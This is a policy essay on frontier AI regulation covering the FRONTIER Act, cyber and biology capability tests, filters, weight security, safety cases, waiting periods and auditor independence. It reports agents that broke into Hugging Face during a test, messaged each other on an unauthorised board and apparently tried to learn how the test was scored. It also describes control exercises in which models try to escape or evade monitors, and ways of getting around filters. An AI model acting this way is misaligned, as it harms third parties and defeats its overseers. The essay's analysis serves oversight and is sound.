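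For the very large developers, the FRONTIER Act also sets a standard for how much protection is enough. Independent assessors would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This would allow a lot of risk if it were applied as a simple expected-value test. For example, a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could carry up to a 2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The people harmed may also receive little of the benefit. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefits, would protect them better.

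A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. But the July version no longer counts a failure of safeguards as an incident. If a customer got past the filters and obtained instructions for a weapon, the developer would not have to report it unless harm followed. By then, other developers whose filters have the same weakness would have lost the chance to fix it beforehand. Trahan could restore the June wording, perhaps only for serious failures, as part of her planned expansion of incident reporting.

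### What the cyber tests show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four connected sections. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A model being tested starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it. In each attempt, it can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

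Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The model completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

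Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. But attackers who can try again don't need a high rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Real networks may not allow so many attempts. AISI's simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and they begin with the attacker already inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do at least as well on an undefended network, because performance was still improving when the tested models reached the token limit and developers have released newer models since.

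AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to review their frameworks only once a year, so models that are well below a trigger at one review might reach it by the next.

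The jump from three successes to six came from a newer version of the same model. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report whenever a developer releases a model that is new or has a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as new features or the release of weights. Further training that makes the same product better at attacks might not qualify. The Under Secretary has to write detailed criteria for substantial modifications and should try to include gains in measured capability.

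### What the biology trial shows

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group could use language models available in mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Both worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

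In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group. That is about four people against five, too small a difference to mean much. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

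The comparison with the internet suits the legal definition, which counts only help that people can't get from public sources. The trial gives good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It can't show how much a model helps people with laboratory training, who may be the more likely attackers. It also didn't test the models of 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of them. In June, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks. He has access to Anthropic's internal tests, but a chief executive's forecast is weaker evidence than a trial.

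The trigger for cyber duties can use direct measurements, because a simulated attack is quick to repeat on each new model. Developers have usually replaced the models in a biology laboratory trial by the time it ends, so the trigger for biological duties has to use faster, less direct tests, such as whether a model can explain why an experiment failed. These tests may overstate or understate the danger, so the trigger should be set lower, even though this will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

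Some tests also require secret information about weapons. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (R-New York) introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. His argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, which are the NSA's specialty, but the agency would presumably need experts from elsewhere for biology.

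### Filters and access for vetted users

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that scan questions and answers and block suspicious ones. A determined user can try to get around these safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless.

Filters also block legitimate work. Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. Out of a billion requests, it would stop 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones and about a million harmless ones. It would block security engineers and biologists most often, since their ordinary work looks most like an attack.

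Graded access reduces this problem. The developer sells a version with strict filters to the public and gives vetted users a version that refuses less. Applicants typically have to show who they are and what they need the model for, and the developer can monitor their use and withdraw access. Anthropic's programme for security work is called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber. The news site CyberScoop reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks has tested models through both, including Mythos from April.

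The FRONTIER Act accommodates this kind of release. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can delay its public report if it sends the report to the Under Secretary before or at release. Defenders could then start work before the public learns what the model can do.

Approving more users protects more systems but also gives criminals more chances to reach the model, because anyone who steals an approved engineer's password gets that engineer's version of it. A short list of users could leave out the software suppliers that a small water utility depends on, since the utility is unlikely to have anyone who could use the model. The leading companies currently choose the users, which also gives them power over other businesses.

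Vetted users' advantage may last only months. In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Filters on the developer's servers and vetting of its customers have no effect on downloaded copies.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who steals the weights of a closed model also escapes these controls. The developer would lose a valuable asset, but the victims of a later attack could lose far more, and the developer has little financial reason to consider their losses when it sets its security budget. This difference is the main argument for regulating weight security.

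Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compared four ways to get AI developers to protect their systems:

- Congress could make security standards compulsory, with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend operations.
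- The government could buy only from developers that meet its standards.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Developers could regulate themselves and exchange intelligence and expertise with the government.

Mitch and colleagues rate only compulsory standards as high on security, because a statute covers every high-risk developer and can require protection against a foreign state's hackers. They also expect such standards to impose the greatest costs on the industry. Purchasing rules would miss any developer that doesn't sell to the government. An industry certification scheme would probably set weaker requirements to attract companies, although its members' technical knowledge could make those requirements more practical. The ratings are judgements based on other industries, since no AI security regime of this kind has a record to study. They conclude that strict government standards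 may be warranted if decision-makers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, which the definition in the FRONTIER Act already assumes.

Even so, the bill requires less than the compulsory model. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers how it protects unpublished weights. Very large developers have the same duty, because each tier takes on the duties of those below it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The laboratory from the earlier example needs no framework because it has no revenue. It would have to report a theft of its weights but would have no duty under the framework provisions to prevent one. Its weights would be as useful to a thief as those of a company with customers, so the security duty should apply to every frontier developer.

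### Defences outside the companies

Some attackers will get hold of a capable model whatever the developers do, but governments can still make it harder for them to cause damage. For cyberattacks, this mostly means finding and repairing software flaws before anyone exploits them. The June draft had a section on support for the maintainers, often volunteers, of critical open-source software, which anyone may use. Gottheimer wants more staff, technology and money for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps water systems, hospitals, electric grids and local governments defend themselves.

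One of the best places to stop a biological attack is where digital information becomes physical material. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that can check who the customer is and compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms before shipping it. This screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including a stolen or downloaded one. But nearly every supplier has to take part, because an attacker can go to one that doesn't check or divide an order among several. Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who already has a dangerous sample.

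Defenders can repair software much faster than they can protect a population, so the rules for access to cyber and biological capabilities should differ. Suppose a developer gives security companies a new model 60 days before the public, and they find a software flaw in the first week. If the software maker takes three weeks to write a repair and customers take a month to install it, most systems will be protected against that flaw by the public release. Sixty days would not be enough to develop and test a vaccine against a new pathogen, let alone distribute it. A short delay before general release can make sense for a cyber capability, but dangerous biological help should stay restricted until lasting defences exist.

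Overly strict rules also do more damage in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers and often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. A rule that made models refuse all such work would weaken the people protecting hospitals and banks. Far fewer biologists need help with making a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do can apply through an institution that already supervises their work. A ban on giving such help to the general public would hinder legitimate science relatively little, as long as the filters don't block ordinary biology.

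Software repairs protect less completely than the 60-day example suggests. Some hospital equipment runs on programs that nobody maintains any more, and publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. A capable model helps them find it faster. The length of any head start should therefore depend on how quickly operators install repairs, which a regulator could measure.

### Principles or specific rules for weight security

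Legislators also have to decide how precisely to describe each duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure, with specific rules that prescribe a particular test or method. With a specific rule, companies know what they must do and regulators can easily enforce it. But the rule can quickly become outdated, and it can encourage companies to meet its wording without improving safety. A principle is easier to adapt but gives companies less certainty and costs more to enforce.

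Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles while regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build their own expertise, and the law should become more specific over time. This advice assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators have limited expertise. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

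AISI's tests show how quickly a specific rule can become outdated. Its standard set of cyber tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If a 2025 law had used this set to decide when its duties applied, regulators applying it would now have trouble telling a strong model from a much stronger one.

The assumptions fit weight security less well than they fit testing or filters. Banks, armed forces and software companies have protected valuable files for decades, so many basic practices are well established. Intelligence agencies probably know more than AI developers about how foreign states steal data. Developers also have too little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits others. Weight security should therefore have more specific rules from the start.

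If the law set only a general principle, a developer would have to protect its model weights against the attackers likely to want them. After a theft, the developer could claim that nobody could have stopped a foreign intelligence service, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. If the law set only specific rules, it might require the developer to keep a register of every copy and have two people approve each transfer. An inspector could easily check both, but a developer could comply fully and still overlook an AI agent with access to the servers that store the weights.

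A combination would work better. Congress could put the principle in the statute and name the kind of attacker developers must be able to resist. The Under Secretary could put the specific controls in regulations, which the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives already requires him or her to review every year. Outside specialists would then try to steal the weights under controlled conditions. If they succeeded against a developer that had followed every control, that developer would have to close the route they used, and the Under Secretary could require other developers to do the same.

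## Duties against misalignment before a model is released

Filters and vetted access matter once outsiders can use a model, but a misaligned model can do harm before then. A duty that begins at public release therefore comes too late to address much of the alignment risk, and it never applies to a model that the developer doesn't release.

During training, a model practises long tasks on real software and can reach the internet if the barrier around it is weak. One OpenAI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). During testing, evaluators give the model hard problems and may switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, puts more valuable systems within the model's reach. Anthropic's *When AI builds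 itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A misaligned model in that position could weaken the software that monitors it or interfere with the training of its successor.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

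METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents in the test isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

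OpenAI treated the incident as evidence of growing risk. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, describes work on securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and improving alignment. Heath (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had also paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei acknowledged that the attack did little tangible damage but argued that more capable systems behaving this way could do far more, for example by building lasting networks of hijacked computers.

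Sceptics think the test was badly run. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that the agents had learned these tactics in training, which rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately disabled safeguards that its commercial products use. The essay compares such tests to prototype flights, which push an aircraft to its limits to find where it fails. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

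This explanation is plausible and fits METR's finding about the scoring. It is a good argument against attributing desires to the agents but a weak one against regulation, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and the damage to a victim is the same whether or not the attacker wants anything. Similarly, aircraft manufacturers need permission for test flights and generally have to keep them away from crowded areas. If rewarded cheating, impossible tasks and a poor barrier are enough to produce an attack on another company, a law can require developers to check for these conditions beforehand.

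### What current law would have required

The EU AI Act has the widest duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. But the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market, according to a summary of an analysis by competition lawyer Stijn Huijts. If OpenAI ran the July test on a model it had not yet offered in the EU, it probably had no duty under the Act to prevent or report the attack.

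The answer could differ if OpenAI already sold a version of the same model in Europe, because a regulator could then argue that the incident revealed a danger in a product on the market. But under the Act, an incident is serious only if it causes serious harm to people, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or breaches fundamental rights. An attack with little tangible damage would probably not qualify. The EU would therefore need to extend the duties back to the start of training and make developers report some events that cause no serious harm.

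California's SB 53 goes further on both points. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The July test measured cyber skills, so the exception for provoked deception might not apply, but lawyers could argue for months about whether the risk had materially increased. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give OpenAI an easier defence, because it no longer counts a failure of safeguards as an incident in itself.

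### Risk assessment before training and internal use

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. The first would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Each assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

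Before training, the developer has no model to examine, so it has to assess the training plan. It can report how the previous model misbehaved and what has changed since, forecast the new model's abilities from smaller training runs, and have outsiders search a sample of the training tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating. It should also state in advance which results would make it stop the run. Otherwise it can explain away any result once it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing.

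Before internal deployment, the developer can test the model, but no accepted test can show that a model is aligned. If evaluators see no serious misbehaviour in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a month by employees would cause about 1,000 incidents a month. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as in tests, which is uncertain if it can recognise tests.

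The assessment should therefore give more weight to facts an inspector can check, such as which systems the model can change, what share of its actions a person or automated system reviews, how long a reviewer takes to respond to an alarm, and whether staff can cut off every running copy. In July, honest answers on the last two points might have been more useful than another alignment score.

A company can still write an assessment to satisfy the law without changing what it does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He thinks the three leading companies could game it too if they chose to. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its own policy alongside it. His objection is a reason to require companies to report data and specific decisions instead of general descriptions,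 and to have outsiders audit the result, which Amodei also supports.

### Reporting near misses and deception

A near miss is an event in which a model gets past a control without causing serious harm. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. If one developer's agents find a way to communicate through a shared file store, other developers may have the same flaw and can fix it before an accident.

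Developers will report little if each report brings a fine or a bad headline. To avoid this problem in aviation, the United States lets pilots report to NASA in confidence, and its aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI law could protect a developer that reports a near miss within a few days and fixes the cause, while punishing concealment. The regulator could publish what it learned from the near miss without naming the company, unless outsiders had suffered harm.

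The duty needs a list of observable events, since "misalignment" is too vague to report. A developer could have to report whenever a model:

- leaves its assigned environment or enters a system without permission;
- disables, evades or misleads a monitor;
- conceals an action or gives a false account of it;
- copies its weights or sets up an unauthorised channel to other agents.

The Hugging Face agents did several of the things on this list. Developers can apply the list without resolving whether models have volition, because they only have to compare what the model did with what it reported. Computer logs usually show what the model did, so the law should require developers to keep them, together with the model's instructions, its written reasoning and any alarms. The written reasoning is useful evidence but not proof, since it may leave out what determined the model's behaviour. For tests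 designed to provoke deception, regular reports of the total number of incidents would be enough, because reporting each one separately would overwhelm the regulator and discourage testing.

A company may report few violations because it monitors poorly. A regulator can check this by having testers plant violations without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches 80 of 100 planted violations and finds 40 real ones in the same quarter, the best estimate is that 50 real ones occurred and the team missed 10. This estimate is too low if real violations are harder to notice than planted ones, but it is still a better basis for comparing companies than the number of violations they report.

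### Safety cases for large training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. British regulators have long required one for offshore oil platforms. The operator must make the argument, and the operator can't proceed just because an official has found no fault. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to show before a large training run that neither the training nor the planned internal use is likely to lead to a catastrophe.

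In a safety case, a developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that containment would hold even if the model tried to cause one, or that the model will not try. The first argument is getting weaker for cyberattacks, because the models of spring 2026 did so well on AISI's simulated networks. The third requires an alignment test that nobody has. Most of a safety case would therefore have to be about containment.

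Developers can produce evidence about containment by testing it. One team instructs a capable model to escape, sabotage code or hide its work, while another team tries to stop it using only the monitoring planned for the real run. The developer reports how often the attack succeeds, fixes the weaknesses and repeats the exercise. Methods for examining a model's internal workings can add to this evidence, but they are still too limited to be sufficient on their own. The approval should also cover only part of the run, because the model may turn out stronger than forecast. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei suggested such checkpoints, where a model that reached a set capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance.

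OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each capability limit, and the limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. For the first limit, developers would focus on showing that people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable.

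OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the *i*-th token of a text, its perplexity over *N* tokens is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Developers can forecast perplexity from smaller runs, so a forecast could trigger a duty before a large run starts.

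Perplexity has serious defects as a legal test, however. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The post also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. A regulator could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely, but would need direct tests of dangerous abilities for anything more.

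### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's fourth principle is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future. He accepts using AI to help researchers, which Anthropic already does heavily.

His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to much more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt, so researchers could use the model to study its own flaws or find security holes. The rule would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened in a test, because testing would continue throughout the wait.

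Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on the capabilities of future models. Amodei presents this as an experiment that the company may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

To see how much a wait would slow development, suppose that each generation takes a developer 120 days of work, all of which requires the newest model, so the work can't start until the wait ends. With a wait of *w* days, the developer completes 365 / (120 + *w*) generations a year, which is 3.0 with no wait, 2.7 with a wait of 14 days and 1.9 with a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. The 14-day wait cuts the number of generations by 10%, and the 75-day wait cuts it by 38%.

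A wait has a larger effect when research is faster. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, from research based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress two to 20 times faster. The table applies those factors to the 120 days. The last row is an extreme case because the computing for a large training run may itself take weeks.

| Work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
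|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 days | 61 | 18 | 4.5 |

A 75-day wait allows fewer than five model generations a year, however fast development becomes, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. Only the longer wait therefore puts a real limit on the runaway case that Amodei fears.

These figures overstate the delay if the developer can start on the next generation during the wait. Staff can collect data, build computing clusters and plan the next training run without using the newest model. If 60 of the 120 days of work can be done during a 75-day wait, each generation takes only 15 days longer and the developer still completes 2.7 a year. If 75 days of work can be done in that time, the wait adds no delay.

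Human-led research has a similar effect. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If researchers worked at half speed without the new model, they would complete 37.5 days' worth of work during a 75-day wait. A generation would then take 157.5 days, and the developer would complete 2.3 a year. Researchers would probably work faster than that, because they could still use the previous model under the rule.

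A developer could cancel out the delay entirely by saving up its improvements and putting them into fewer, stronger models. If each generation brought 63% more progress than before, 1.9 generations a year would add as much capability as 3.0 did. Evaluators would have more time with each model but would face a bigger jump in capability, which could be more dangerous overall. An agency should therefore base the length of the wait on how far the new model exceeds the last one it examined.

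### Objections to the wait

Many safety researchers think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the waits "too fast" and argued that nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence instead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait and imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add 84 days in total at 14 days each, or 450 days at 75 days each.

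The July incident supports the critics of the shorter wait. METR published its findings 37 days after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. Two weeks is enough to run standard tests, but investigators needed more than twice that to explain a single event. A sixty-day wait would have left them some time to act on the findings.

Verification is harder. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, it said laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. For a waiting period, an inspector could check which teams used the new model and for what. Anthropic has begun to require access-restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News, and this should make it easier to keep records of that use. But a developer could still get around the waiting period by using an intermediate version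 before training officially ends, having the new model write training data during the wait, or describing capability research as safety work. It could also do so by deciding that the new model isn't much more capable than the last.

A statute could close most of these routes. It could start the wait when anyone first uses a version above the previous model's level, cover the model's outputs as well as the model, and keep the results of exempt safety work from capability teams until the wait ends. Embedded evaluators could examine unclear cases. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that companies publish information on trends in automated AI research and that Congress require them to disclose how they manage its risks. The trend data would show whether a wait was slowing that research.

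Anthropic's lobbying also makes some people doubt its commitment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay, notes that the company has supported only one federal bill, which it drafted itself, and that the bill didn't attempt what the essay describes. His criticism is about whether Anthropic will help pass such a law, not whether the law would work.

Businesses that wait also fall behind those that don't. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article, reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and that a Google manager said in September the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Falling behind is a strong objection to a voluntary wait, but a legally required wait would bind Google and Anthropic alike. Among American companies, the burden would then fall mainly on users, who would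 get better models later.

China is the harder problem. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. In the simplest case above, a 75-day wait leaves a developer working on its next model for only 120 days out of every 195. If Chinese developers kept working at full pace, they would erase a six-month lead in about 15 months and a 12-month lead in about two and a half years. With a 14-day wait, the six-month lead would last more than four years. Amodei wants to combine the wait with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. To hold the lead steady under a 75-day wait, those measures would have to slow Chinese development by 38%, unless American developers could keep working during the wait or China agreed to a similar limit.

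## Who checks the companies

A waiting period or safety framework does little good if no outsider can tell whether the company followed it. Legislators can assign the job of checking compliance to a government laboratory, licensed private auditors, an industry body or embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. A checker who depends on the company has a reason to overlook problems, and one who knows little about the company may miss them.

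| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Access | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Officials | Taxpayers | Whatever a law or agreement grants | Officials, who decide what to publish |
| Licensed private auditors | Usually the company, from an approved list | Usually the company | Set by statute and contract | The company and the regulator, perhaps with a public summary |
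| Industry body | The body | Members, through fees | Set by the body's rules | The body and its public supervisor |
| Embedded evaluators in late 2026 | The company | The company or the evaluator's donors | Close to an employee's, at best | The company first, then the public after redactions |

Government testers don't need the company's business, and they can use classified information about weapons. But Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers to cooperate. Governments also have their own interests. One that wants rapid growth in AI may not welcome bad results, and one that dislikes a company could test it harder than its rivals. A published testing standard would make both kinds of bias easier to spot.

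Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body under public supervision. American stockbrokers already have a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that examines brokers, charges them fees and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than a government laboratory and update its tests without waiting for Congress. All members would pay into one fund, so no evaluator would depend on a fee from a single developer.

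FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can upset any one of them without risking much of its funding. An AI body would get most of its money from about three companies. Suppose it has a budget of $300 million and three members with revenues of $70 billion, $60 billion and $20 billion, who pay in proportion. The largest would contribute $140 million and could put heavy pressure on the body by threatening to leave. Membership would therefore have to be compulsory, and the public supervisor would need to set the budget and appoint most of the board.

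Embedded evaluators have the best view of a company's work. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that evaluators can't learn about these from the model alone. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

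### What the laws and bills require

California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. Illinois went further in SB 315, which adds outside audits.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to the audit market. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register helps a regulator exclude dishonest auditors, but it still lets developers hire their own auditors.

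The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of each large developer and independent assessments of the very large developers' models. The government would license private organisations to do this verification and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and promotes it to policymakers. Fathom expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than legislators could update a statute. It also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

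Competition could make verifiers worse if developers choose among them, because a verifier could win business by asking fewer questions. The threat of losing a licence deters this only if the government finds out about poor work, and catastrophes are too rare to expose it in time. If a lax verifier approved a model with a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, it would take 50 years on average for a catastrophe to occur and alert the government.

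Trahan's revisions of November 2026 would improve the arrangement. According to her section-by-section summary, the government would assign evaluators to developers, and the evaluators would be guaranteed access. A developer could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator or keep awkward evidence from a strict one. The drafters should also remove the developer's control over payment, since an assigned evaluator may still hesitate to criticise a company that can delay or dispute its invoices.

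### What happened when auditors stopped working for the plants

An auditor who wants to be hired again has to keep the client happy. The client pays now, while people harmed by a bad audit may not learn about it for years. The auditor can help the client without lying, by testing when systems are running well, accepting a doubtful explanation or describing a serious weakness in mild language. Honest auditors may also lose business to more lenient ones, so the problem can get worse even if few auditors set out to deceive anyone.

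The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to submit an annual audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the others in the old one.

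Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more accurately under the new one, so better incentives seem to have made the same auditors more honest.

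Legislators can apply the lesson about incentives to AI with some confidence, but they can't assume the effect would be the same size. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. A law that assigned evaluators but let companies pay them, or that never checked the evaluators' work, might achieve much less.

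Pollution in Gujarat is also easier to measure than AI safety, because it has a legal limit and an accepted test, and a second technician can sample the same chimney. Evaluators of AI have to judge whether a safety framework is adequate or whether a model would misbehave in a situation nobody has tested. Two honest experts can disagree on these questions, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either was lax. A second evaluator can still repeat some parts of an audit, including tests on a saved copy of the model and checks of the computer logs. A regulator could also test evaluators by planting flaws for them to find, as it could with a developer's monitoring team.

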